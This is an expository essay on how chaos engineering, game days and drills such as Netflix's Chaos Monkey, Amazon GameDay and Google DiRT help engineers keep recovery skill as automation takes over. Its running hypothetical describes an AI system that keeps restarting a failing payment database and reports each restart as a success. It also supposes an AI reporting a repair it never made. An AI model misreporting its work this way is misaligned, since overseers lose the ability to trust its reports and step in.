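# Chaos Engineering, Game Days and Failure Drills as Ways to Preserve Recovery Skill

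## Recovery skill and why automation erodes it

Chaos engineering, game days and failure drills are ways of practising for breakdowns. In chaos engineering, engineers break part of a service, often a live one, in controlled experiments to check that the rest keeps working. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which staff respond to a failure that colleagues have staged or caused. Airlines and nuclear plants have related practices: pilots fly by hand for a stretch, and reactor operators rehearse emergencies in simulators. These exercises test equipment, but they also give people practice. That practice matters more as machines take over daily work, because the people who must step in when a machine fails have fewer everyday chances to learn how.

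Suppose a team runs an online payment service that an AI system monitors. When something breaks, the AI system reads the logs, finds the cause and makes the repair, usually before any engineer has started work on the problem. The engineers read its summaries and approve the larger changes. After two years of this, payments begin to fail one night for some customers. The AI system restarts a database repeatedly, because restarts fixed most of the earlier faults that looked like this one, but each restart lengthens the queue of waiting payments. An alert wakes the on-call engineer, who has to diagnose a service she last repaired herself two years ago.

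Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) report in *Managing the Human Fallback* that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it. They describe the engineer as the fallback for the moments when the AI is wrong, unavailable or unable to handle a problem. As the AI improves, those moments become rarer, and engineers get fewer chances to prepare for them.

### What the skill consists of

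Recovery skill is the ability of people to notice that an automated system has failed, find out why, and restore or take over its work. A team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed research on human cognition to give estimates of operator error a firmer basis. It sorted operators' work into five functions: detecting and noticing, understanding, decision-making, action, and teamwork. A later NRC method for calculating the probability of human error uses much the same list, but replaces teamwork with coordination between teams.

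The NRC had reactor operators in mind, but the list fits the payment team well enough. The engineer must notice that the restarts are not working, even if the AI system reports each one as a success. She must work out that the problem is in the queue. She must decide whether to stop the AI system, and perhaps whether to halt payments, which costs money. Then she has to type the commands herself and keep the bank and the customer-support staff informed. A person can be good at one of these and poor at another. An engineer who knows every command by heart may still go an hour without suspecting the queue.

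A drill is any rehearsal of a failure response, whether on the live system, in a simulator or on paper. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, in a live or test system, to see how the system and its staff respond. Some drills use fault injection, but a team can also rehearse by talking through an outage with nothing broken. If the software handles an injected fault by itself, the staff get no practice.

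### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how automation erodes this skill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants, where operators keep variables such as temperature and pressure at their proper values. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators must then monitor the machine and, when it does not work properly, take over or call someone more experienced.

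Taking manual control requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, and the output follows smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has spent years watching may be a novice again. When the process swings, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter load than usual.

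Operators need to know how a process behaves to diagnose its faults. They can retrieve that knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge held that people acquire it only by using it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The operators who monitored automated plants in her day relied on their experience of running plants by hand, and the worry was that their successors would have no such experience.

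An operator also needs a running picture of what the process is doing now and what it will do next, which Bainbridge called working storage. This picture takes time to build, so operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately doesn't have time to build this picture, and so decides on very little information.

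Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective lookout for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the system, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people copy down figures without taking them in. More fundamentally, engineers install the computer because it decides faster and better than the operators do, so the operators cannot check its decisions as it makes them. A writer on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) described the same problem in software, where the automated part of a job shared by people and computers sets the pace and the people have to keep up.

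Bainbridge based her argument on other researchers' studies of vigilance and plant control, and on plants she knew, including one where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The separate steps of the argument have good support, but she ran no experiment for the paper, and the argument as a whole was not tested directly.

Her simplest remedy is to let the operator control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is out of the question, she says the employer must provide a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but fast and accurate reactions need a high-fidelity one. Still pictures of a control panel can train people to spot some faults that show in settled readings, if it is acceptable to wait for the readings to settle. Faults that show only as a change over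 time need a simulator whose readings change. Learning to recognise known faults does not teach anyone to deal with an unknown one.

The main limit of simulator training is that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when a fault is foreseen, if it has never happened, the people who build the simulator may not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies and give operators practice in solving problems with the information available. Written procedures cannot solve this problem, and she found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply intelligence. She would not rely on people at all for failures that unfold within seconds. For somewhat slower failures, an operator can gain time with responses so well rehearsed that they need little thought, but this requires frequent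 practice on a high-fidelity simulator.

Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get their training from daily work, but a plant that rarely needs its operators to step in may need the largest training budget, and its managers will have the most trouble seeing why. The payment team is in this position after two quiet years.

### The lumberjack effect

By Bainbridge's reasoning, the more a machine does, the better things should go while it works and the worse they should go when it stops. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on the main evidence for it, their group's 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). DOA stands for "degree of automation".

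The 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The degree of automation is higher when the machine handles later stages of the work or leaves the person less say at any stage. The stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In a hospital, the corresponding automation would be an alarm for abnormal symptoms, an automated diagnosis, a recommended treatment, and a pump that delivers the drug.

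Because the experiments measured such different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, giving tied ranks where the results did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, and averaged it across experiments. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always went with a lower result) to +1 (more automation always went with a higher one).

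| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and where it is heading, which is close to Bainbridge's running picture. The gain in routine performance is well supported, but the evidence for the losses is weaker. Of the nine experiments that made people resume the task by hand, five found that more automation made them worse at it, three found almost no relation and one found the reverse. The result for situation awareness is barely statistically significant, and the one for workload falls just short. Tau measures how consistently results lean one way, not how large the loss is.

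The damage looked greatest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. Across experiments that spanned this boundary, the tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That number deserves some caution, because only two of the six experiments in the comparison measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's own authors worked on both. If the pattern holds, the payment engineer will perform much better after a breakdown if her AI system has only been giving her diagnoses than if it has also been picking the repairs.

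Most participants in the 2014 analysis by Wickens and colleagues were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect of automation on failure handling among professionals. They had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of failures, and their situation awareness rose. Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment tested a different kind of failure, because a plant valve failed while the computerised procedure system helping the crew kept working. They add that the study had few crews and no measure of routine performance, that its questionnaire asked which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.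 But they concede that their own analysis included few real operators, and they call it an open question how far the effect extends to real workplaces.

The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters for the payment team, whose helper is what has failed. But the student experiments are no better a guide to what a trained crew would do, because none of them gave participants training built around a first failure of the automation. They show something of what happens to people who have not drilled, but they don't show whether drilling would have helped.

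### Three causes of a poor takeover

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a takeover can go badly: the person's competence has deteriorated, they have not followed the current situation, or they defer to the machine. These reasons look alike from outside, but whether a drill helps depends on which one is the cause.

The payment engineer once knew how to trace a failed payment from one end of the system to the other, but that skill has decayed. How fast such skill fades depends on the task and the kind of practice. A drill supplies the missing practice directly, as long as it exercises the part that has faded. It is harder for a drill to help a new colleague who joined after the AI system arrived and never acquired the skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's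 argument to AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) and warn that some users may never build the foundations of the work they hand over. They propose regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI, among other measures, but they do not test this idea.

An engineer whose skills are intact may still not know that the AI system changed the queue settings on Tuesday, and she could not have learned it from a drill held last month. A drill can rehearse where to look, whom to ask and how to keep the service stable in the meantime, which is roughly what Bainbridge meant by buying time. Beyond that, the remedy depends on how the work is divided, especially on whether people still make some of the decisions. The lumberjack experiments mostly concern this lack of current knowledge rather than the loss of skill, since students who learn a task for an experiment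 have no old skill to lose.

Misplaced trust is a separate problem. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) distinguishes automation complacency, which is expecting the technology to work without knowing whether it will, from automation bias, which is relying on it without checking what it does. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, according to which experts are also prone to automation bias, and training or instructions have not prevented it. An ordinary drill does little about misplaced trust, because everyone taking part already knows that something is broken. To address it, an exercise would have to include a machine that is confidently wrong, with no warning. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, with a miss leading to a break, a change of task or retraining.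 This is better at measuring misplaced trust than at reducing it. Bainbridge had earlier warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

The case for drills is strongest as a remedy for decayed skill, but it depends on whether deliberate practice can replace the practice that daily work used to give. Gan and Gan think it may, because people can keep the ability to check a machine's work without keeping every task through which they learned it, and simulations or designed exercises might replace those tasks. They point to medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has beaten traditional clinical training for specific skills. But they doubt that designed exercises reproduce the range of cases found in routine work, and say this needs checking task by task. Their doubt is serious because two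 years of ordinary faults would have given the payment engineer a great many problems that nobody had selected, most of them dull. Quarterly exercises over the same period give her eight, all set by someone who knew the answers. Whether exercises are enough has to be settled by an unaided test rather than by hours spent in them, since the test measures what people can do with the automated aid switched off.

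## Netflix: shutting down live servers on purpose

The best-known practice of deliberate failure began at Netflix, where engineers wanted to test software rather than train people. In August 2008 a corrupted database kept Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days, according to *The Origin of Chaos Monkey* (2018), a history by Gremlin, which sells fault-injection tools. Netflix then moved its systems to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet as instances, virtual machines that each behave like a separate server.

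Ali Basiri, a senior engineer at Netflix, says in TechHQ's *How Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering* that an instance might last days or weeks rather than months or years, and could disappear in the middle of the night, when engineers found it harder to respond quickly. His colleagues asked what would happen if instances disappeared during working hours instead, and so often that nobody could ignore it.

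### Chaos Monkey

Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down live instances at random. Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, explained in ACM Queue in 2013 how it chose them. The program read a registry of all running services, and once an hour it made a random draw to decide which instances to shut down. Each service had a default probability of losing an instance, and its settings could change that probability or exclude the service. A service with a one-in-forty chance each hour would lose an instance about once in a forty-hour working week. A version released in late 2016 instead schedules shutdowns by the average time between them.

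Chaos Monkey runs only on weekdays during working hours, so that engineers are there to respond if a shutdown breaks something. It soon exposed many weaknesses. Netflix engineers quoted by the IEEE Computer Society give the example of a server that synchronised some of the settings for DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses. Somebody had patched the server by hand. When Chaos Monkey shut it down, Amazon replaced it with a new one that lacked the patches, and an incident followed. The server would have failed eventually anyway, perhaps at night and after everyone had forgotten the patches.

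Engineers responded by building services that didn't rely on any single instance and that had fallbacks, which are default responses for when something else is down. If the service that recommends films fails, for example, customers see a list of popular titles. Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* quotes an early Netflix post that set the rule that each system has to succeed even all on its own. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all Netflix engineers now routinely design services to survive the loss of an instance. By 2012 Chaos Monkey had shut down over 65,000 instances in the company's live and test systems, and most of the time nobody noticed, according to a Netflix announcement that SiliconANGLE (2012) quoted.

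### Losing a data centre or a region

In a 2011 blog post, Netflix introduced a "Simian Army" of further programs. Latency Monkey delayed replies between services to imitate a service that had slowed down or stopped. Other programs looked for existing problems. Doctor Monkey, for example, searched for unhealthy instances, and Security Monkey searched for security violations and expiring certificates. Netflix acknowledged in the post that much of the army was still an aspiration. In the slides *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, Hochstein (2018), a Netflix engineer, recalls that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he arrived, and that Latency Monkey was too dangerous.

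Chaos Gorilla simulates the loss of an availability zone, Amazon's term for a data centre isolated from others nearby. It can either cut the zone off from everything outside it or shut down every instance there. Netflix wanted to confirm that its services would shift their work to the remaining zones without users noticing or anyone stepping in. In 2013 the control system for rebalancing the load was still unfinished, so engineers ran Chaos Gorilla by hand, and Tseitlin compared these runs to game days.

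Chaos Kong simulates the loss of a whole region, which contains several zones. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect customers' requests to other regions and watch the effect. It is the closest of these exercises to a drill, because engineers redirect traffic in the same way when a region is really in trouble. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues say that Netflix ran the exercise once a month, but they report nothing about how well the people involved performed.

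### From random shutdowns to controlled experiments

By the time Hochstein joined, Chaos Monkey had exposed the weaknesses that show up when a single instance disappears. Many of the remaining problems lay in the connections between services, since a service can keep running while it responds slowly or returns errors. In 2014 Netflix introduced Failure Injection Testing (FIT), which marks chosen requests so that a particular call from one service to another fails or slows down. Engineers could limit the fault to a single customer account or spread it over 10% of customer traffic. Choosing how much traffic to affect was hard, because too much would hurt customers needlessly and too little could leave a weakness hidden. Even after a test, engineers could not always tell whether the fault had done any harm.

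Netflix's engineers solved this with controlled experiments, using a method that Basiri, Behnam and colleagues set out in four steps. Engineers first choose a measurable signal that shows the service is working normally. They then hypothesize that this signal will stay the same for two groups of users. Next, they cause a realistic fault for one group only. Finally, they try to disprove the hypothesis by looking for a difference between the groups.

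Netflix's signal is the number of customers who start streaming a video each second. It changes slowly and predictably over the day, and it falls if customers cannot watch. An online shop might count completed purchases instead, and the payment team from the previous section could count completed payments. Engineers also watch finer measures, such as processor load, and may stop an experiment early because of them. They do not base the hypothesis on these measures, because a busy processor may not affect any customer. Netflix's engineers have looked at the stream-start graph so often that they can tell by intuition whether a dip is normal. They learned this skill, which helps them notice failures, from daily work rather than from exercises.

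*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bookmark service, which records where a customer stopped watching a film. If it fails, customers should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. An engineer tests this on the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP, which Netflix built to run such experiments. In the example, the service that calls the bookmark service runs on 180 servers. ChAP makes two copies of the calling service, with two servers each. It randomly assigns 1% of customers to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own copy. For the experimental group, every call to the bookmark service fails. Since the two copies are the same size and have the same settings, a difference in stream starts between the groups points to the injected failure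 as the cause.

ChAP also protects customers during experiments. Netflix's usual monitoring data are reliable only after about five minutes, so ChAP keeps its own count of successful and failed stream starts, updates it every second, and stops the experiment if customers are affected too badly. Experiments run only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. Concurrent experiments together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region. After an experiment, another program compares the two groups statistically.

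Basiri, Behnam and colleagues recommend running experiments on the live system, because no test copy behaves exactly like the real one, and Netflix's system is too large to copy in full. They also recommend repeating experiments automatically, because Netflix's engineers change its code and settings hundreds of times a day and results soon go out of date.

The automated experiments found several wrong settings and some services that were more important than their owners had intended. In one experiment, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call between services. The calling service had a small pool of workers for these calls, and each could wait much longer than a reply normally takes. Soon every worker was waiting, so the service rejected new requests and customers got the fallback. The fix was to give up on slow replies sooner. In another case, the system coped well when ChAP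 made a service return errors. Later, during an incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find it. FIT could not reproduce this failure because it could cause only one type of error at each point. Bainbridge saw the same limit in simulators.

### How much Netflix's own numbers prove

The most detailed evidence comes from September 2014, when Amazon announced that it would reboot about a tenth of its virtual servers to fix a security flaw. Netflix ran its live databases on more than 2,700 machines, or nodes, using a database program called Cassandra, and 218 of them were due for a reboot. A database is harder to restart than a server that streams video, because it holds data that other services need. The manager of the database team said he felt ill when he saw how many nodes were on the list, until he remembered the Chaos Monkey exercises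 (InfoQ, *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes*, 2014). Of the 218 nodes, 22 were on hardware that did not restart properly. Netflix (2014) says that its automation detected and replaced them all "with minimal human intervention", and that the company had no downtime that weekend.

Netflix had prepared for this for about a year. Cassandra had handled failures fairly well before, but had needed a lot of human help. *Introducing Chaos to C* (Kalantzis, Do and colleagues, 2013) describes what the database team did before letting Chaos Monkey shut down live database nodes. The team set up monitoring that could distinguish a lost node from a temporary network problem, and wrote software that starts a replacement. The new node copies its data from the other nodes, since Netflix keeps three copies of everything. The scripts made mistakes at first, and the team corrected them over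 the following months while Chaos Monkey kept shutting nodes down.

The account is good evidence that the recovery software worked in a real event that Netflix had not planned. The event also differed from Netflix's own exercises. The company had taken out a third of its machines with Chaos Gorilla, but it had never tried losing a tenth of them one by one over several days. The account is much weaker evidence that the software worked because of Chaos Monkey. Netflix says the outcome would have been very different without Chaos Monkey, but there is no comparison case with the same three copies and scripts where it had never been run. The exercises probably improved the scripts, though Netflix doesn't say how many faults they exposed. Companies also have reasons to publish their successes, and the 2013 post ends by inviting readers to apply for a job on the database team.

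Even if the numbers are accurate, they are weak evidence of how well the staff would have recovered the databases themselves. The staff knew about the reboots in advance, the whole database team was on high alert, and the software did nearly all the repairs.

Cameron (2018) reports in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* that when Amazon's database services failed on 20 September 2015, several well-known companies lost hours of operation, while Netflix lost a few minutes. Cameron credits the Simian Army. But those companies probably differed from Netflix in other ways, including how they had spread their systems across Amazon's regions.

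### Recovery without people

In a 2011 post, Netflix compared Chaos Monkey to puncturing a tyre at home every Sunday afternoon and replacing it, to check that the spare is inflated and that the driver remembers how to change a wheel. The driver in this comparison practises the repair herself, but Netflix's engineers wanted the software to recover on its own, so that they would not even notice when an instance failed at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. They could test that automatic recovery every week and still forget how to recover a system by hand.

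Most of the 65,000 shutdowns went unnoticed, so they gave nobody any practice. People had previously done much of the work when a database node failed. Kalantzis and colleagues write that they automated the most common repairs because they are lazy by nature and like to sleep at night. In September 2014 the team had 22 real failures in one weekend and had to step in for hardly any of them.

This was the right decision for Netflix's customers, who should not have to wait for an engineer to replace a server. The loss of practice matters when the recovery software goes wrong, for example by treating healthy nodes as dead and replacing them one after another. An engineer then has to work out what the software is doing, stop it and perhaps replace nodes by hand. Engineers who joined after 2013 may never have done that.

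The failures that engineers still have to handle also become harder. Tseitlin notes that once losing an instance does no damage, engineers have to deal with partly healthy instances, which respond slowly or return occasional errors and are harder to detect and withstand. Engineers then face these faults after losing the easier ones they could have learned on, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators.

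One practice at Netflix works against this loss of skill. Tseitlin says that developers run the services they write and get the call at night when those services break. After each failure, they ask how they could have detected it sooner and how they could cause it regularly. The people who repair a service therefore know how it works, at least while they are still writing it. None of these accounts measures how well Netflix's engineers handle a failure without their tools, before or after Chaos Monkey was introduced, so the loss of skill is a prediction from Bainbridge's argument and not something Netflix observed.

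Chaos Monkey taught engineers to design services that survive failures. Netflix's engineers give different accounts of whether that skill needs upkeep. Basiri told TechHQ that his colleagues would go on designing this way even if Netflix switched Chaos Monkey off. But Basiri, Behnam and colleagues argue that leaving it on ensures that engineers keep designing new services to withstand failures. Switching it off for a year would help settle the question, but neither account mentions anyone trying this.

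The payment team could run its own chaos experiment by slowing the database for 1% of customers and comparing their completed payments with those of a control group. If the AI system handled the delay, payments would hold steady and the experiment would succeed, but the on-call engineer would have nothing to do. To give her practice, her colleagues would have to plan the exercise around the staff, as Google and Amazon do in their disaster rehearsals.

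### Who learns from the experiments

Some practitioners would say the experiments are for learning about a system. *Chaos engineering*, a short O'Reilly book by members of Netflix's chaos team, takes this view. It argues that a test only checks whether something engineers already expect is true, while an experiment can teach them something new. Engineers need such experiments because a service with many constantly changing parts is too complicated for one person to understand.

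The book illustrates this with an invented failure. A phone regains its signal and sends hundreds of saved-up requests at once, all to the same server. The server starts answering from stored copies of the data, which takes so little work that it looks idle. The capacity software detects idle machines and shuts some down, including this one. Its work moves to other servers, customers get less personalized pages and reload them, and the extra requests push more servers into the same state until the service collapses. Each step was reasonable on its own, as was each restart by the payment team's AI system. An engineer who had seen such a chain of events in an experiment might suspect the queue sooner.

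Netflix's later experience suggests that only a few people learned this way. ChAP began as a tool that any team could use to design its own experiments, but few teams used it regularly, even after its builders worked with promising teams one by one. The builders then wrote a program that chose and ran experiments automatically. It ranked the connections between services by how much damage a failure might do, and skipped any experiment it classified as unsafe. Over about three years, the group that built the platform had between one and four engineers. Whenever an automatic experiment suggested a weakness, one of them had to find out whether it was real. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues call this work time-consuming and tedious. It was also practice in diagnosis, which this small group got instead of the engineers who would have to repair the service at night. An AI system that designed the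 experiments and interpreted the results could take over even this diagnostic work.

The other teams did benefit in one way. To choose experiments, the program had to collect details about how services depend on each other, and Hochstein says service owners unexpectedly found this information useful. With it all in one place, engineers spotted some inconsistent waiting times without running an experiment.

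Knowing how a system fits together is only part of the skill of recovery. An engineer who runs a chaos experiment knows what she has broken and when, she has the right graphs open, and the platform will stop the experiment if things get bad. She does not have to notice the failure or decide under pressure whether to halt the service. She has to work out what is happening only when the system does something she did not predict, and even then she knows where the trouble started.

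Two literature reviews reveal little about how much people learn. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024), in *Chaos Engineering*, analysed 96 academic and practitioner sources from January 2016 to April 2024. They describe chaos engineering as a complement to ordinary testing that finds hidden weaknesses by subjecting a system to realistic failures. Their research questions cover definitions, the problems the practice is meant to solve, tools, good and bad practices, evaluation methods, and the state of the field. None concerns whether engineers who take part become better at handling failures.

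*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 practitioner sources, such as blog posts, from 2019 to early 2024 and sorts their content into ten concepts. It links only one concept to people alone, and one more partly to people. It finds that practitioners increasingly emphasise controlled experiments, automation and limiting risk. Of the 50 sources, 32 came from companies that sell chaos engineering tools, and these companies have more reason to write about what their software does than about what engineers learn. A review of what practitioners write cannot show whether the experiments improve recovery skill. That would require comparing how well teams repair an unfamiliar fault when they run such experiments and when they do not.

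## Google, Amazon and Meta: rehearsing disasters with the staff who would handle them

Amazon tested its staff and software together in GameDay, a series of exercises that Jesse Robbins designed there in the early 2000s. Robbins had trained as a firefighter, and his official title was Master of Disaster. In a discussion published in Communications of the ACM after he left, he recalls that Amazon's failures were growing larger and more complex as its sites grew. The company could spend whatever it took to make its equipment more reliable, or accept that failures would happen and choose when to learn from them. Executives backed the second option, and a few big outages around that time made others more receptive.

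Amazon announced each exercise in company-wide briefings, usually a few months ahead. Staff knew they might lose a whole data centre, but not which one or exactly when. Robbins's team then cut power to a real facility and let the systems fail. Staff typically received an alert through the usual channels, such as a report that certain servers had stopped responding, and followed their normal procedures. For one exercise, Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute timetable of how a fire service would deal with a blaze. His team then posed as building staff and phoned the operations teams with updates.

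The months of notice gave teams time to remove all the single points of failure (components whose loss would stop the whole service) they could find. Much of the benefit to Amazon's systems therefore came before anyone cut the power. The power cut still exposed unknown problems, such as monitoring systems that went down with the building just when staff needed them. Other problems appear only during the recovery. Robbins has since worked with growing companies that had to install software on a thousand new machines at once and found that their installation systems could not handle it.

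Robbins learned from the fire service that people have to keep drilling, because competence develops only over time. According to USENIX's *GameDay*, a summary of one of his talks, he claimed that game days expose hidden defects, shorten recoveries, and make people more confident and competent at handling failures under stress. The summary includes no measurements of these effects. He advised beginners to start with small failures announced in advance, and to switch off a whole data centre only when the team has built up trust.

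John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in ACM Queue for holding such exercises on the live system. Like Netflix's engineers, he distrusted test copies, and he added that failing to recover one has no bad consequences.

### How Google runs a disaster test

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, started Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it began with role-playing exercises about catastrophes and natural disasters. *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) describes one from 2007 in which zombies took over a data centre. Kripa Krishnan, who managed DiRT, told Claburn that zombies go after people rather than machines, so the exercise was mostly about people. Google went on to run many thousands of tests on live systems over 15 years, according to Cahoon's *Prerequisites for Chaos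 Engineering*. In the slides *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a Google engineer still describes DiRT as a coordinated set of company-wide events.

Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the tests are organized. A technical team designs the major tests, causes the larger outages, and reviews the tests that other teams write for their own services. A second team schedules all the tests so that they do not interfere with each other. A large test is best designed by people from several departments, because each department knows how its own service can fail and what that service depends on.

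Responders learn the week or month of the exercise three or four months ahead, but not the exact time. Google also bars some people from taking part, including critical staff, experts in the affected area and leaders, so their colleagues have to manage without the person who usually knows the answer. The payment team could apply the same rule to its AI system, which everyone now relies on as the expert, by switching it off for the exercise.

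The main event runs continuously for 72 to 96 hours and involves hundreds of engineers. The big problems generally surface on the first day. On the second, teams in different locations test each other. By the third, people are visibly exhausted, and the organizers want to see how they perform in that state, because in a real emergency there may be nobody to take over at the end of a shift.

Haney, in *Failure Is Not an Option*, notes for a 2014 workshop, lists Google's four rules of engagement:

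- A real emergency takes priority over a simulated one.
- Staff label every message about the exercise clearly.
- The exercise must not affect users outside the company.
- Otherwise, staff treat a simulated emergency as they would a real one.

O'Reilly's *Starting the Exercise* describes a game day run by Barack Obama's campaign that shows why messages are labelled. Just as the organizers were about to cause their first failure, real faults began to affect the payment processor, and the campaign's engineers filled a chat room asking whether this was part of the test. Krishnan acknowledges that Google's DiRT exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue.

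Every test needs a plan for undoing it. Technical experts in a command centre watch all the tests and step in to reverse one or repair the damage. Tests use computing capacity that Google does not need at the time, and if engineers cannot find the fix quickly, the organizers stop the test before the capacity is needed again, according to *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected* (Treynor, 2020). A team can exempt its service by declaring in advance that it would fail, since an outage would teach nobody anything, but expecting the service to pass is not grounds for exemption.

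Reversing a deliberate fault can also go wrong. *Emergency Response*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out which services had hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers aborted the test and tried to reverse the change, but failed because nobody had tested the procedure for reversing it. They restored access to copies of the database by another method, which they had tested, while developers corrected the faulty code. Everything worked again within an hour.

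Haney and Krishnan define a successful DiRT test differently. Haney says a good test finds a weakness that Google can fix before a real disaster, and that if everything goes well, the designers should probably rethink the test. Krishnan says in the Communications of the ACM discussion that a test succeeds only if everything works when Google repeats it.

Participants file a bug report for everything they find broken, including procedures. About 50 staff around the world, mostly volunteers, also take notes during the event. The organizers then spend a couple of weeks turning about a thousand issues into a report and a list of fixes. Krishnan says Google can easily close 80% to 85% of the issues once the right people have the right information.

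### What the tests exposed

In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, by shutting down a data centre that ran many internal systems. Several services turned out to run only there. Some teams had tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their workstations at headquarters, but the organizers had disconnected headquarters as well. The shutdown also disrupted the systems that check people's identity, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all decided to have dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

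Offices in other parts of the world then had to take over on-call duty. Some had all the expertise they needed, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that the "earthquake" had disrupted. Google moved a system for approving business requests to another site, but all the important approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could appoint others.

In another test, a data centre had to run on its generators through a long simulated power cut, and its staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

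The emergency communications plan also worked poorly at first. During the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the conference call on time. At the next drill, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and everyone else heard hold music.

In these tests, recovery often depended on something that the disaster had also knocked out. The organizers once shut down the building that housed the system for paging on-call engineers. Thousands of alerts piled up, and when the organizers reversed the test, the alerts all reached the engineers at once, who could not tell real alerts from those caused by the drill. Better diagnostic skill could not have overcome these obstacles. But the tests also gave staff practice in working with people they seldom met, which Krishnan lists as one purpose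 of the exercises.

Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, six years after Google began its DiRT exercises. Krishnan told Claburn that the company's technical infrastructure came through fine, but that the storm exposed many gaps it had not addressed. Some employees had flooded homes, no power or no information about how to reach colleagues, and their worries overwhelmed the incident managers. The organizers rehearsed this problem in a later exercise, bombarding the managers with messages from imaginary stranded employees who wanted to know whether Google would pay for their flights. To Krishnan's surprise, the participants organized themselves and handled it well.

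Staff get less practice at noticing a failure because they know an exercise is coming and the alerts are labelled. Some tests give them more of this practice. Krishnan's team sometimes has someone put corrupt data into a system to see how long it takes to find the problem. Google's security staff also attack the company's own systems, typically warning only senior leaders, according to *Disaster Planning* by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues. O'Reilly's *Real Breaking* describes how the Obama campaign's organizers simulated human error by skipping a step, such as starting to copy a database, and saying they had done it. The same trick could imitate an AI system that reports a repair it has not made, giving the payment team practice at checking such reports.

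### The Wheel of Misfortune

Robinson and colleagues write that people who do not regularly practise responding to incidents lose the skill and take longer to recover a system. They present this as Google's experience and give no data. A yearly company-wide event is too infrequent to count as regular practice, so Google's teams also hold smaller exercises.

The best-known exercise is the Wheel of Misfortune, which Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes (SRE stands for site reliability engineer). Ideally a team plays it every week. A game master prepares a failure and picks two colleagues to act as the on-call engineers in front of the group. He announces an alert, and they say what they would check or do. He tells them what they would see, such as the shape of a graph on a monitoring screen, and they choose the next step. If they ask another team for help, he plays that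 team. For 30 to 60 minutes they try to find the cause. The game master steers them back if they spend too long on a false lead, and he may add pressure by asking, for instance, how they would stop the company losing money.

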